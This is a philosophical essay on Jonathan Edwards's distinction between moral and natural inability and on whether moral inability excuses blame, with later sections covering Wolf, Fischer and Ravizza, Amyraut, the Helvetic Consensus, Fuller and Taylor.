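Edwards next says that the difference between moral and natural necessity lies less in the connection than in "the two terms connected". When a falling branch breaks a man's arm, both cause and effect are physical, whereas when envy leads him to slander a neighbour, the cause is a disposition and the effect is a voluntary act. The slander may still follow from the envy as surely as the fracture from the blow. Edwards thinks we contrast nature with choice mainly because the regular course of nature is easy to see in material things, while the causes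 of our choices are harder to make out, but he does not deny that choice also arises from nature.

Edwards therefore cannot defend blame by saying that moral necessity is weaker and leaves some chance that the person will act otherwise. If moral necessity is compatible with blame, it must be because of what it connects.

### Moral and natural inability

The two kinds of inability follow from the two kinds of necessity. We are naturally unable to do something when we cannot do it even if we will to, because something outside the will prevents us, such as a defect of understanding, a weak body or an external obstacle. We are morally unable to do something when we lack the inclination to do it or have a stronger inclination against it. Edwards also describes moral inability as a lack of sufficient motives in view, or the presence of stronger motives against the act, which he thinks comes to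 the same thing.

Edwards gives the example of a child who loves his father and is unable to kill him. The child may be strong enough and have a knife to hand, but his affection makes the act unthinkable. Similarly, a very malicious man may be unable to do his enemy a kindness, or even to wish him well, and a drunkard, in certain circumstances, may be unable to keep from drinking. All three have the physical ability and the understanding that the act requires. The child's inability is to his credit, which shows that moral inability is not always a defect.

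The reference to motives "in view" makes some cases hard to classify as moral or natural inability. Suppose a man does not visit his sick neighbour because nobody has told him she is ill. He has no motive in view for going, which sounds like moral inability. Yet he may be as kind as anyone, and Edwards would surely want to excuse him. Thomason reports that Edwards says later in the book that we cannot justly blame people for being ungrateful to a benefactor they do not know about. To be consistent, Edwards has to count a lack of motive as moral inability only where the person knows the relevant facts and they fail to move him.

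Moral inability can be habitual or occasional. Habitual inability comes from a settled disposition or the settled lack of one, as when a man with no gratitude in him cannot be grateful to anybody. Occasional inability comes from the motives of the moment and concerns a single act. For example, a kind woman who has just read an insulting letter may be unable, for that moment, to answer it kindly. If the prevailing motive always determines the will, then everyone who makes a choice is morally unable, in this occasional sense, to choose differently, just as a man who picks tea was unable to pick coffee.

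We speak of inability more readily where there is a habit, and Edwards explains this well. A drunkard may resolve in the morning not to drink that night, but in the evening the craving returns and he drinks. His earlier will opposed his later one without success, which resembles the ordinary case of trying and failing. Edwards calls this only an "appearance and shadow" of real inability, because at the moment of drinking the man is not willing to do anything else, even if he still judges that he should not drink. A passing motive is usually easier to overcome. The kind woman, for example, can leave the letter until tomorrow if she expects it to make her angry.

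One inability can also be greater than another. A man who can lift at most 100 pounds is as truly unable to lift 101 pounds as 10,000, but his inability to lift 10,000 is greater because he falls much further short. The same is true when the inability lies in a person's motives. Two drunkards may both be certain to drink tonight, even though a slightly better reason to stay sober would stop one and hardly anything would stop the other.

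After defining moral inability, Edwards says that "inability" is an improper word for it, because in ordinary speech people are unable to do something only if they would fail even when willing. However malicious a man is, he can keep from striking his neighbour, because his hand would stay at his side if he chose. A drunkard can keep the cup from his mouth in the same sense. William Wainwright similarly argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jonathan Edwards* that even if resentment causally necessitates a cruel act, it does not follow that the person would still have done it if she had chosen not to.

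Edwards thinks the word "inability" is even less suitable for acts of will than for outward actions. To say that the malicious man cannot will to be kind "if he will" is a contradiction, because once he wills it he has done it. He has the faculties, and "nothing is wanting but a will". Critics have disputed ever since whether someone who could act if he chose, but cannot make that choice, is really able to act.

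### Liberty and moral agents

In the last of the five sections, *Concerning the notion of Liberty, and of moral Agency*, Edwards defines liberty as the power and opportunity to do as one pleases. Constraint takes it away by making people act against their will, which Calvin called compulsion. Restraint takes it away by stopping people from doing what they will. The man on the riverbank, who was hard to place in Calvin's and Turretin's schemes, is under restraint because he wants to save the child but cannot swim. Liberty in this sense does not depend on how a person came to make a choice.

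Edwards holds that liberty belongs to the person and not to the will. A bird let out of a cage has the liberty to fly, but it makes no sense to say that the bird's power of flying has that liberty. He thinks his opponents make this mistake when they give the will a power to determine itself. He also takes them to require that the mind be evenly balanced before it chooses, although Molina's definition of a free agent did not.

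The example of the bird also shows that liberty is not enough for blame. For Edwards, a moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally good or evil. Such a being must have a sense of moral good and evil, and of what deserves praise or blame, reward or punishment. It must also be able to be influenced by moral reasons presented to its understanding. The sun does great good by warming the earth, and a fire may burn down much of a city, but neither has this sense or capacity, so neither deserves reward or punishment.

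Animals are a harder case, because they can be useful or harmful and often do as they please. Edwards excludes them because they act from instinct, without reasoning or reflection, and have no sense of desert. Turretin had said that a horse is not free, because it does not judge. Edwards can grant that the horse is free and still deny that it is to blame for a kick. He would have to say that a dog that cringes after stealing meat fears a beating without thinking it deserves one, even if the dog might seem to feel guilty.

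For Edwards, a moral agent need not be subject to law. He calls God a moral agent in the fullest sense because God sees what is morally good and acts on it, though God is under nobody's command and threats and promises cannot influence him.

Edwards requires that moral reasons be able to influence a moral agent, but a thoroughly wicked person may never act on them. He distinguishes the natural image of God, in which human beings were made, from the moral image. The natural image consists largely in the faculties that make someone a moral agent, such as understanding and the power to choose. The moral image was the goodness human beings had at first. A person who has lost that goodness but kept the faculties is still a moral agent, so Edwards must mean that the wicked have the faculties needed to respond to moral reasons, even if their inclinations always prevent them from doing so.

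## Edwards's arguments that moral inability does not excuse

Edwards's definitions leave the question of blame open. A critic can agree that the drunkard lacks only the will to stay sober and still think someone who cannot have a better will deserves no blame. Edwards answers this objection in Parts III and IV of *Freedom of the Will*. His usual opponent there is Daniel Whitby, an English clergyman who defended Arminian views in *Discourse on the Five Points* (1710). Whitby held that nobody deserves praise or blame for what they could not avoid, and he made no exception for inabilities that lie in the will.

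### Commands address the will

In *Command and Obligation to Obedience, consistent with moral Inability to obey*, the fourth section of Part III, Edwards asks what a command is for. A general who orders an advance wants his soldiers' legs to move, but he can reach their legs only through their wills. To consent or refuse is an act of will, so people obey or disobey with the will, and the body matters only because it normally does what the will directs. Edwards argues as follows:

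1. A command properly asks for an act or state of the will.
2. It can ask for a will that the person does not yet have, since otherwise there would be no use in giving it.
3. The person may still lack that will after hearing the command, since otherwise nobody could disobey a proper command.
4. Someone whose will is still opposed after hearing the command is morally unable to obey it.
5. So a command can properly require what a person is morally unable to do.

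The second and third premises are hard to deny, but the fourth needs a defence. Edwards defends it by appealing to his view that a present will cannot oppose itself. No earlier choice can oppose it either, since he is speaking of the first choice in the matter, which governs the rest. He considers the reply that a person could at least hold off and think it over. But deciding to think it over is itself an act of will, and someone may be as unwilling to deliberate as to obey.

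"Morally unable" could mean two things in this argument. If it means only that the will to obey is missing, an Arminian can accept the fourth premise, because the disobedient do lack that will. If it means that the prevailing motive left no other choice possible, the Arminian denies the premise, and nothing about commands proves it. When Peter denied Christ, he lacked the will to confess him, but it does not follow that he had to lack it. To show that he had to, Edwards relies on his claim that the strongest motive always determines the will, which he says he has already proved. Without that claim, the argument shows that lacking the will to obey does not cancel a command, but leaves open whether the command is cancelled when a person had to lack that will.

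Edwards also argues that it is his opponents who make commands useless. If an act of the soul determines the will before any choice, nobody can perform that act in obedience to a command, because it is not an act of will. If choices happen by accident, laws cannot regulate them. And if freedom requires an evenly balanced will, every effective law takes freedom away, since laws are meant to incline the will to one side. These are good objections to a will that acts for no reason. But Reid would not recognise his own view in any of these three accounts of the will, because he thought that the person makes the choice and that motives influence it without determining it.

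Estlund, in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), reaches Edwards's conclusion without Edwards's theory of motives. He distinguishes being unable to do something from being unable to muster the will to do it. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to bring himself to dispose of it properly. Bill is able to take the rubbish out, so the requirement still applies to him despite his selfishness. Estlund then imagines a line of people behind Bill and sees no reason to think it would matter if every human being shared his disinclination. This helps Edwards, since the Reformed hold that the whole human race shares the inclination to sin. But someone can have an excuse for failing to meet a requirement that still applies, so Edwards still needs an argument about blame.

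Arminians can also agree that God's commands still stand. The Society of Evangelical Arminians' *Commands and Invitations for the Impossible* replies to Edwards with an example from *Star Trek*. Captain Kirk orders Spock not to blow up the ship, but Spock starts a self-destruct timer that nobody can stop. Kirk has no reason to withdraw the order merely because Spock can no longer obey it. Likewise, God did not have to withdraw his commands when humanity fell in Adam, although he could not justly have commanded the impossible in the first place. This account traces the fault to the act by which Spock, or Adam, lost the ability to obey, whereas Edwards thinks a person's present bad will is enough for blame.

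Edwards adds that if God can command people who are morally unable to obey, he can also sincerely invite them, because an invitation expresses the speaker's will exactly as much as a command does. The Society of Evangelical Arminians replies that if Bob invites Sue to a party while hoping she will stay away, he misleads her, even if he would let her in. This is a fair criticism of Bob, but it is less relevant to whether Sue is to blame. If she stays away out of spite, Bob's hope that she would stay away does not make her spite any better.

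### The most wicked would be the most excused

Edwards's next argument, from the same section of Part III, is that if disinclination were an excuse, wickedness would supply its own defence:

1. A person's wickedness consists in the strength of their evil inclinations.
2. The stronger those inclinations are, the greater the person's moral inability to do good.
3. If moral inability excused, a greater moral inability would excuse more.
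4. So if moral inability excused, the most wicked people would be the most excused.

Edwards argues that moral inability does not excuse, because if it did, the most wicked people would be the most excused, and nobody believes that. Suppose two landlords evict a sick tenant. One hesitates for a week first, while the other enjoys it and never considers an alternative. If lacking the inclination to be merciful were an excuse, the second landlord would have a better excuse than the first.

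The argument works against anyone who excuses people simply because they did not want to do right. But an Arminian can say that people are excused when they cannot *change* what they want. Suppose the second landlord became cruel through years of small choices and could still become kinder, while a third has been just as cruel since infancy and cannot change. On this view only the third has an excuse, although he is no more wicked than the second. Greater wickedness no longer brings a greater excuse, so the absurd result does not follow.

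Edwards grants that people may resolve in advance against a settled habit and fail, as his drunkard does. But he thinks they never really oppose the inclination itself. They like what they are inclined to and dislike only something that comes with it, as a drunkard may love drink but hate the debts it causes. In *The Reasons Why Some Think It Contrary To Common Sense*, from Part IV, he says the same of wicked people who wish they loved God. They dislike the consequences of not loving him, and he sees no virtue in that. If Edwards is right, the third landlord has no genuine wish to be kinder, and his failure to change is further evidence of his cruelty.

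This argument covers people who are content with their vices, however fixed those vices are, but it is much less convincing as a claim about everyone. A father with a violent temper may loathe it because it is cruel to his children, and may have tried everything he can think of to be rid of it. His concern for them is a good inclination, but it is weaker than the bad one. Edwards could give him credit for the concern and still blame him for the temper. But partly excusing this father does not reward him for being wicked, so the argument does not rule it out. Estlund similarly allows that addictions, phobias and compulsions can cancel a requirement, although ordinary selfishness cannot.

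An opponent could instead deny that a greater inability must excuse more. They might say that a strong evil inclination makes a person worse until it becomes irresistible, and that blame lapses only then. Edwards replies to this in his third argument.

### Difficulty outside the will and inside it

Edwards observes that natural obstacles excuse by degrees. If the only bridge is down, we do not blame a doctor for failing to reach her patient. If the road is merely flooded and she stays at home, we blame her somewhat, but less than if it had been dry. Similarly, the more the circumstances would have brought about a good result whatever the person wanted, the less credit the person deserves for it.

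Difficulty inside the will has the opposite effect, according to *It Is Agreeable To Common sense, And The Natural Notions of Mankind*, the fourth section of Part IV. We think worse of a man who insults people from rooted malice than of one who does it on a bad day. We admire a judge who could hardly bring herself to take a bribe more than one who wavers. Edwards concludes that moral necessity cannot be an excuse:

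1. If something wholly excuses an act, then anything that comes close to it excuses the act in part.
2. A strong evil inclination comes close to a moral necessity of doing wrong.
3. A strong evil inclination does not excuse in part, and in fact increases blame.
4. So moral necessity does not wholly excuse.

The first premise is meant to rule out a sudden end to blame. If we blame a man more as his chance of doing right falls from one in two to one in a thousand, it would be odd, but not incoherent, to stop blaming him when the chance reaches zero. We give people more credit for solving harder chess problems, though nobody can earn credit for solving an insoluble one. An opponent may likewise hold that blame increases with malice for as long as the person has some control left. This view fits Edwards's examples, because we usually assume that malicious people could have held back.

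The credit we give for overcoming temptation also seems to count against Edwards. A recovering alcoholic who refuses a glass of wine appears to deserve more credit than someone who has never liked wine, even though the alcoholic came much closer to drinking. But if praise rises as doing right approaches necessity, the person who never liked wine should deserve more.

Edwards can answer by appealing to degrees of strength. If the craving had a strength of twenty and the alcoholic still refused, his resolve must have been stronger than twenty, while the other guest needed hardly any resolve. The alcoholic's struggle is evidence of a strong good inclination, and we praise him for that inclination. Edwards honours Christ for obeying "under such great trials", although he thinks Christ was certain to obey. A temptation can be severe even when the person is certain not to give in.

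Cases in which people do give in are harder for Edwards to explain. Suppose two clerks betray a friend to the secret police, one for a small bribe and the other after three days of torture. The tortured clerk had by far the stronger motive, yet almost everyone would blame him less. He talked because he wanted the pain to stop, so by Edwards's definitions his inability to keep silent was moral. Edwards can reply that wanting pain to stop is not an evil inclination. The tortured clerk may have cared a great deal about his friend, whereas the clerk who took the bribe hardly cared.

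This reply is good, but it qualifies the third argument. Blame now depends on what a motive reveals about the person's heart, and a strong motive may raise or lower it. Edwards's statement that moral inability "never can excuse any person in disobedience" is therefore too general. It holds at most for inability that consists in a bad inclination, which is all the Reformed doctrine of sin requires.

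### The two prisoners

Edwards's opponents compared God's commands to ordering a man without legs to walk, or calling a prisoner to come out of a locked prison. Edwards replies with two prison stories.

In the first story, a man has been imprisoned for offending his king. After a while the king comes and promises to forgive him, free him, and give him wealth and honour if he will come out, fall down before him and humbly beg his pardon. The prisoner heartily repents and is ready to humble himself, but he cannot come out because he is confined by strong walls, brass gates and iron bars.

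The prisoner in the second story is haughty, ungrateful and wilful. He grew up with traitorous principles, hates his lawful king and has rebelled against him. After he has spent a long time in prison, in heavy chains and miserable conditions, the king takes pity on him, comes to the prison, and has his chains knocked off and the doors opened wide. If the rebel will come out, fall down before the king, admit that he has treated him unworthily and ask forgiveness, he will be free and have a place of great dignity at court. The rebel is too proud and malicious to accept. His pride binds him "by binding his heart", and his hatred influences him more than all the king's kindness.

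Edwards grants that both prisoners find it impossible to do what the king asks, and that evil dispositions may be as immovable as the bars of a castle. If impossibility always excused, we would have to excuse both men. We excuse only the first, so impossibility does not always excuse, and a man hindered by pride and malice is still to blame.

Edwards's comparison of the two prisoners is not quite fair, because they differ in character as well as in what keeps them inside. The first has repented, and we would think better of him whatever we believed about necessity. To keep the character the same, suppose the proud rebel is behind the locked gates when the king calls to him. He cannot come out, and he would not if he could. Nobody would blame him for staying inside, but his contempt for the offer seems as bad as before. Edwards would welcome this result, since he holds that a command is addressed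 first to the will, and to the body only through the will.

A more serious doubt is that readers may not imagine what Edwards tells them to. He says the rebel could not possibly be pleased to come out. But when we picture a stubborn man sitting beside an open door, we naturally suppose that he might relent tomorrow, and our indignation may depend on that. If we keep in mind that no kindness, argument or length of time could have changed him, we may start to pity him. His upbringing makes pity more likely, although Edwards mentions it as if it were just another point against him.

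In Edwards's theology, no sinner is in the first prisoner's position. Someone who truly wanted to repent would already be repenting, because God asks for a change of will. Edwards therefore finds it unreasonable to compare sinners with a man who has lost his legs.

### God, Christ and people whom God gives up to sin

Whitby had admitted that God lacks the freedom to be anything but good. In *God's moral Excellency necessary, yet virtuous and praiseworthy*, which opens Part III, Edwards uses this admission against him:

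1. God is necessarily good.
2. God deserves the highest praise for his goodness.
3. So someone can deserve praise for what is necessary.

If Whitby were right, we would owe God no more praise for his goodness than we owe the sun for its brightness, and a moderately good man could claim an honour that God could not. Edwards asks what this honour could be, since the Bible gives God more love, admiration and gratitude than anyone else. He adds that Arminians themselves rely on God being necessarily good when they argue that certain Calvinist doctrines must be false because a good God could not do such things.

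Turretin's similar appeal to God's goodness left open whether creatures on trial need a further kind of freedom. Edwards addresses this point in *The Acts of the Will of the human soul of Jesus Christ*. He gives eleven reasons why Christ's human soul could not sin, most of them based on promises. For example, God had sworn that the Messiah would succeed, so Christ could not fail. God had also saved people who died before Christ was born, relying on what Christ would later do. Yet Christ was under commands, and God promised him rewards. Christ also meets Whitby's three signs that someone is on trial: the Bible calls their afflictions trials, they receive promises, and Satan tempts them. Edwards says that if necessity ruled out merit, Christ would deserve no more praise than a clock, and less than the least of the saints.

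Simon Episcopius, a leading Remonstrant, held that Christ could have sinned. Turretin replied, in a passage Johnson quotes, that such a Christ could not have saved us. Other Arminians might accept that Christ was certain not to sin but deny that he was *unable* to. They could say that God made the promises because he foresaw how Christ would freely choose. Edwards's arguments from the promises do not rule this out, because moral necessity is a connection between motives and choices, and a promise does not show what moved Christ's will. His claim that God's Spirit upheld Christ under temptation is more relevant, since it identifies a cause.

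In the third section of Part III Edwards turns from praise to blame. He discusses people whom God "gave up" to their own desires, as Paul says of idolaters in the first chapter of Romans. Once God has given them up they are certain to go on sinning, but according to the Bible they are still to blame. He also cites Judas, whose betrayal Christ had foretold. But Paul presents the giving up as a punishment for turning away from God, so an Arminian can say that the idolaters, like Spock, brought the necessity on themselves.

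Edwards thinks self-inflicted inability is not what we resent. If a man with an invincibly malicious temper injured us, he says, we would resent it quite differently from an injury by a delirious man, even if the delirious man had caused his own madness. This shows that causing one's own condition is not enough for that kind of resentment, though it might still be necessary, along with the malice.

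### Wolf's asymmetry between praise and blame

Edwards can infer the sinner's guilt from God's praiseworthy goodness only by assuming that if necessity is compatible with praise, it is also compatible with blame. The American philosopher Susan Wolf denies this in "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980) and *Freedom within Reason* (1990). The Diversity Reading List's *Asymmetrical freedom* gives the 1980 paper's slogan as "To be free is to be determined by the Good."

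Wolf gives the example of a woman who sees a boy drowning and jumps in to save him without deliberating. Fischer and Ravizza (1992) report in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* that the woman understands the situation so well, and has such a strong moral commitment, that she could not have left him. Wolf thinks she deserves praise all the same. But Wolf would not blame a kleptomaniac, or someone whose deprived childhood left them unable to do the right thing for the right reasons.

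Russell (2024) describes Wolf's best-known case, JoJo, in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*. JoJo's father, a brutal dictator, brings him up to share his values. As an adult, JoJo is as cruel as his father and acts on values that are his own. But his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong or to correct those values, so Wolf holds that he is not responsible.

Both verdicts follow from Wolf's condition that a responsible person must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. The rescuer has this ability, because she is using it, and she does not also need the power to do wrong. A wrongdoer has it only if they could have done right, and so could have done otherwise. God and Christ meet the condition, but Edwards's sinner does not if being morally unable to love God counts as lacking the ability. So Wolf can accept everything Edwards says about God and Christ and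 still excuse the sinner.

Wolf objects to psychological determinism, not to determinism as such. Her example of a blameworthy person is Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Wolf thinks Rose may still be able to grade the papers even if physical laws determine what she does, but would lose that ability if her psychology determined her to do wrong. Moral necessity in Edwards's sense is psychological, so Wolf rejects blame in the cases where Edwards most needs it.

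Few philosophers have followed Wolf. Russell quotes Gary Watson, who said in 2013 that he knew of only one other adherent, Dana Nelkin. A review of Nelkin's book, *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2014), describes Nelkin's view as a descendant of Wolf's, in which people are responsible if they act with the ability to recognise good reasons and act for them. Mayr (2019) defends a restricted version in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, arguing that praise cannot generally require the ability to act otherwise.

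Reid, on the other side, would withhold praise as well as blame from people who could not have done otherwise. An ancient author said that Cato, the Roman statesman, was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replied that, taken literally, this is praise of Cato's constitution and not of Cato. Anyone who agrees with Reid has to explain why God deserves praise for being good if he too could not be otherwise.

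Compatibilists usually reply to Wolf that people can be to blame for what they could not avoid. Fischer and Ravizza's example is Joe, who decides to push a child off a pier. Unknown to Joe, an accomplice named Max has put a device in Joe's brain that will make him push the child if he wavers. Joe never wavers, so Max never uses the device. Joe could not have done otherwise, but he is clearly to blame. Fischer and Ravizza pair him with Martha, who quickly decides to rescue a drowning child. If she had considered not doing so, irresistible guilt would have driven her into the water anyway. They conclude that neither praise nor blame requires alternatives. They say Wolf's wrongdoers have an excuse because something that undermines responsibility, such as a compulsion, actually produces what they do.

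Joe's case shows that wrongdoers who could not have done otherwise are sometimes to blame. But it helps Edwards less than it first appears to, because Max's device has no influence on what Joe does, whereas the sinner's evil inclination both produces the sin and makes it unavoidable. Fischer and Ravizza themselves consider restricting Wolf's thesis to cases where the factor that makes an act inevitable also helps produce it. They call the restricted thesis "highly attenuated" and doubt that it would settle the traditional worries about free will. But they do not refute it, and it would excuse Edwards's sinner.

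The American philosopher R. Jay Wallace, whose theory Russell sets beside Wolf's, offers a reply that suits Edwards better. According to Wallace, responsible people need the general power to grasp moral reasons and control their conduct by them, but they need not be able to use that power on the particular occasion. We can still fairly expect a professional athlete to make easy catches after he drops one, because he has the skill. Edwards similarly holds that the wicked have lost their original goodness but kept the faculties of a moral agent.

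The analogy is weaker for sinners than for athletes. We know that the athlete can catch because he usually does, but on the Reformed view no unconverted person has ever loved God as the law commands. Edwards would have to point instead to other uses of the same faculties, such as when an unconverted woman loves her friends or recognises an injustice. Wallace also allows that extreme difficulty in grasping or following a moral demand may lessen blame. Edwards could not accept this where the difficulty comes from a bad heart.

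The argument from God and Christ therefore refutes Whitby's general principle for those who accept the argument's premises, but it does not by itself show that sinners are to blame. Edwards's examples of malice, especially the rebel in the open prison, are better evidence for that.

### Edwards's rule on ignorance

JoJo cannot see that cruelty is wrong, and Edwards does excuse some people who fail to see what they ought to do. His rule in *Command and Obligation to Obedience, consistent with moral Inability to obey* depends on why a motive failed to move the person:

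- If it failed because the person lacked the capacity to understand, or had no adequate means of knowing about it, the inability is natural and excuses entirely.
- If it failed because of the state of the person's will or heart, the inability is moral and does not excuse at all.

Edwards gives the example of gratitude for a generous act. A man who knows about the kindness but has a "vile and ungrateful temper" is to blame for feeling no gratitude. If he did not know about it and had no means, suited to his faculties, of finding out, he has a complete excuse. For the same reason, nobody has to love an admirable person they have had no chance to hear of, and God cannot require all the same spiritual duties of human beings as of angels, who understand far more.

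A man who does not know who paid his debts because he threw the letter away unread had the means of finding out, so Edwards's rule does not automatically excuse him.

Edwards has a matching rule for bodily actions. People who fully will what the command requires have done their duty, even if they fail to carry it out, so a man on a riverbank who wants to save a drowning child but cannot swim is perfectly excused. He thinks every real excuse is a lack of understanding or of strength, since even a locked gate is an obstacle only to someone who is not strong enough to break it or clever enough to open it.

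Edwards's rule is hardest to apply when a person's false beliefs and bad heart have developed together. JoJo knows that his victims suffer, but he does not see their suffering as a reason to stop. Under the rule, he is to blame if this is because he is cruel, but he should be excused, at least in part, if his father taught him falsehoods that he had no means of correcting. The rebel in the prison raises the same difficulty. If he has only ever heard that the king is a usurper, his refusal to bow might be an honest mistake, and Edwards has to rely on the man's pride and hatred to justify blaming him. One could test this by giving the rebel good evidence that the king is his rightful ruler. If he still refused to come out after understanding it, then ignorance had not been keeping him inside.

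## The dispute among Calvinists over natural ability to obey

Edwards held that sinners have the faculties they need to obey God and lack only the will. Calvinists had already been arguing about this for a century. One party taught that sinners keep a natural ability to obey, and that God's commands and punishments would be unjust without it. Its opponents replied that sinners' inability to obey is natural, because people are born with it and only grace removes it.

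### Amyraut's wings, eyes and geometry student

Moïse Amyraut (1596–1664) taught theology at Saumur, the French academy whose doctrines Turretin opposed. Because of rumours that he leaned towards the Arminians, he set out his views in *A Declaration of the Faith of Moïse Amyraut*, a Latin work translated into English by the AI model Claude Opus 4. Amyraut had a darker view of human nature than many of his critics. He thought if God left people to themselves, everyone would become as wicked as the worst criminals, even in civil life. He also agreed that nobody believes the gospel unless the Holy Spirit enlightens them.

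Yet Amyraut also wrote that people can believe if they will, a phrase some readers found absurd or dangerous. He defended it by considering two reasons why nobody believes unaided: either people have no faculty for believing, or they have one and something stops it from working. He rejected the first by comparing a missing faculty to our lack of wings. Since God gave us no wings, it would be unwise of God to command us to fly and unjust to punish us for staying on the ground.

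The Heidelberg Catechism answered that God gave Adam the ability to obey, and that Adam lost it for himself and his descendants. Amyraut fully accepted original sin, but he thinks this answer is not enough if the descendants have no faculty at all. Suppose God had entrusted everyone's eyes to Adam, and Adam had destroyed his own sight and ours through his own fault. It would still make no sense to order us to see, and it would still be unjust to punish us for failing. This is a strong objection to resting blame on inheritance alone.

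Amyraut concludes that people have the mental faculty to obey but that something obstructs it. He excuses infants, the insane and the senile because they effectively lack the faculty, but not a drunkard, who clouded his own mind. Most unbelievers are sane, and some are very clever, so he reasons that the obstruction must be wickedness, which leaves them able to reason but corrupts their judgment of what to live for. He adds that lawmakers sensibly give laws to bad people as well as good ones, and that greater wickedness brings less excuse, as Edwards would also argue.

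Amyraut then compares two students. One is slow at geometry and cannot follow a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, however much he wants to. Nobody would tell him that he could understand it if he willed. The other hears a philosopher recommend temperance and cannot see anything good in it. He cannot blame a slow mind, because the lesson is not difficult and it is his desire for pleasure that blinds him. Amyraut thinks the gospel is like the lesson on temperance, because it offers something to love as well as something to believe, and its hearers understand what it asserts.

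The comparison works well for the gospel's calls for people to change their lives. It is less convincing for historical claims, such as Christ's resurrection, since someone might doubt these after an honest look at the evidence. Amyraut assumes that the gospel bears such clear marks of truth that only perverse desires and habits could explain unbelief, but he admits that people who have never heard of Christ cannot learn these facts from nature, even if their minds are in perfect order.

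In Amyraut's last example, God simultaneously commands an Ethiopian to change the colour of his skin and to believe the gospel, which he has just heard clearly explained. Without grace the man will certainly do neither. He has a good excuse for not changing his skin, because it would stay the same however much he wanted to change it, but he has no excuse for his unbelief, because he would have believed if he had willed to. This comparison is better controlled than Edwards's two prisoners, because the same man, with the same character, fails to obey both commands.

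Amyraut's explanation of "in our power" assumes part of what he needs to prove. He says that an act we ought to do is in our power if our mind and will alone are to blame when we fail to do it. Someone who doubts that unbelievers are to blame will therefore also doubt that believing is in their power. Amyraut admits that in another sense believing is not in their power, since corrupt people never believe by themselves and never can. He says they have a remote power, meaning a mind made for believing, but lack the proximate power that would lead to belief.

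### The Swiss reply

Eleven years after Amyraut's death, Swiss theologians condemned the Saumur teaching in the *Helvetic Consensus Formula* (1675). Canon XXI allows people to call the inability to believe "moral" insofar as it concerns a moral subject or object. But it requires them to also call it "natural", because people have it from birth and only God's almighty grace can remove it. Canon XXII condemns those who call the inability moral but refuse to call it natural. According to the canon, they also say that people in any condition can believe if they want to, and that faith in some way comes from the believer.

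Amyraut said that people can believe if they will, but he denied that fallen people produce faith by themselves. He accepted that this inability to believe is natural in the sense of being inborn. He preferred to call it moral because, when people contrast the two words, "natural" suggests something outside our control that deserves neither praise nor blame.

Much of the dispute was therefore over the meaning of "natural". Both sides thought the inability to obey was natural in the sense of being inborn. Amyraut denied that it was natural in the sense that a person would fail even if they willed to obey, and nothing in the two canons contradicts him. These positions are compatible because an inborn trait, such as a cruel temper, can consist entirely in what a person wants.

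The underlying disagreement between Amyraut and the Swiss was about what makes it just to blame sinners. Amyraut thought a just command requires some faculty for obeying it now. The Swiss relied more on Adam's sin. According to canon X, God counts that sin against all of Adam's descendants, and their inherited corruption is just only because that sin came first. Someone who accepts this account has less need to find an ability that sinners still possess. Amyraut directed his story about the eyes against this way of justifying blame.

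### Fuller and the duty to believe

In England the same question affected what ministers could preach. Christ Over All's *Andrew Fuller and The Gospel Worthy of All Acceptation* describes the High Calvinists' argument that sinners have no obligation to believe in Christ because they are unable to. Priest (2001), in *Andrew Fuller's Response to the "Modern Question"*, says that in 1707 the Congregational minister Joseph Hussey became the first to raise the question of whether faith is a duty.

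Andrew Fuller, an English Baptist minister, argued in *The Gospel Worthy of All Acceptation* (1785) that faith in Christ is a duty. He had first read Jonathan Edwards's *Freedom of the Will* in about 1777, according to *Moral and Natural Inability*, and he made Edwards's distinction between natural and moral ability central to his case. He called natural ability "the power of the hand" and moral ability "the power of the heart".

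The standard reply to the High Calvinists was that we lost our ability to obey but God did not lose his authority to command. Fuller thought this was partly true but insufficient. If a man goes blind through his own misconduct, we may punish him for the misconduct, but we cannot blame him for failing to read the Bible afterwards. For Fuller, natural inability excuses a person, whatever caused it.

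Fuller therefore cannot rely on Adam's fall to explain why unbelievers are to blame, and has to show that only their own aversion prevents them from believing. He points out that people who dismiss the distinction in religion readily use it in their own defence. A servant who has neglected his work will plead that he was willing but unable. If his master replies that the servant was unable only because he was unwilling, the servant takes this as a reproach. This is good evidence that people do not normally accept unwillingness as an excuse, although the master probably assumes that the servant could have been more willing.

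Fuller also claims that nobody can be both naturally and morally unable to do the same thing. He says that a man who has never been able to see cannot shut his eyes against the light. But Edwards's proud rebel would be unable in both ways if the prison gates were locked.

Fuller thinks High Calvinists and Arminians both believe that people have no duty where they have no grace. High Calvinists conclude that those without grace have no duty to believe, while Arminians conclude that God gives grace to everyone. Fuller objects that if God must give grace before he can fairly command anything, grace is something he owes us rather than a gift.

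Fuller saw that two meanings of "natural" were easily confused, and he warned that confusing them would keep people arguing without settling anything. When Calvinists call depravity natural, they mean that people have it from birth, but by natural powers they mean the faculties that make someone human and accountable.

### Taylor's power to the contrary

In Fuller's account, sinners have everything they need to obey except the will. Nathaniel William Taylor, a professor at Yale's divinity school, thought they could also will differently. *A Genetic History of the New England Theology* (Foster, 1907) quotes an 1828 sermon in which Taylor said that human nature is such that people "will sin and only sin" in all the appropriate circumstances of their lives. But Taylor called this nature the occasion of sin and denied that it was the efficient cause. He argued that God could not take away a person's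 power to sin without destroying their moral agency.

This freedom to choose either way is usually called "power to the contrary". Foster says that Leonard Woods, a professor at Andover Seminary, opposed Taylor because Woods did not believe in such a power. Taylor was separating certainty from necessity. I may be certain that a friend will accept a job without thinking that she is unable to refuse it. Likewise, Taylor held that everyone will certainly sin, although everyone is able not to.

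Joseph Harvey, a Connecticut pastor, asked how Taylor could be certain that everyone will sin if each person is free not to. Taylor had explained that parents indulge their babies long before the babies know right from wrong. He argued that by the time a child understands a duty, the habit of self-indulgence is so strong that the child is sure to give in to it. Harvey replied that this explains how the desires grow but not how they lead to a choice, and Foster thinks he was right to press this objection.

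If the habit guarantees that the child will sin, Taylor has returned to what Edwards called moral necessity, but if it only makes sin very likely, we would expect at least a few of the billions of people who have lived to have avoided it. Taylor believed he was expressing Edwards's real meaning more clearly, but Foster thinks he had moved much further from Edwards than he realised. Asahel Nettleton, who knew Taylor at Yale, had noticed the difference early. In *The New Haven Theology*, Nettleton recalls a dissertation Taylor wrote as a student, which Nettleton took to affirm "the self-determining power of the will".

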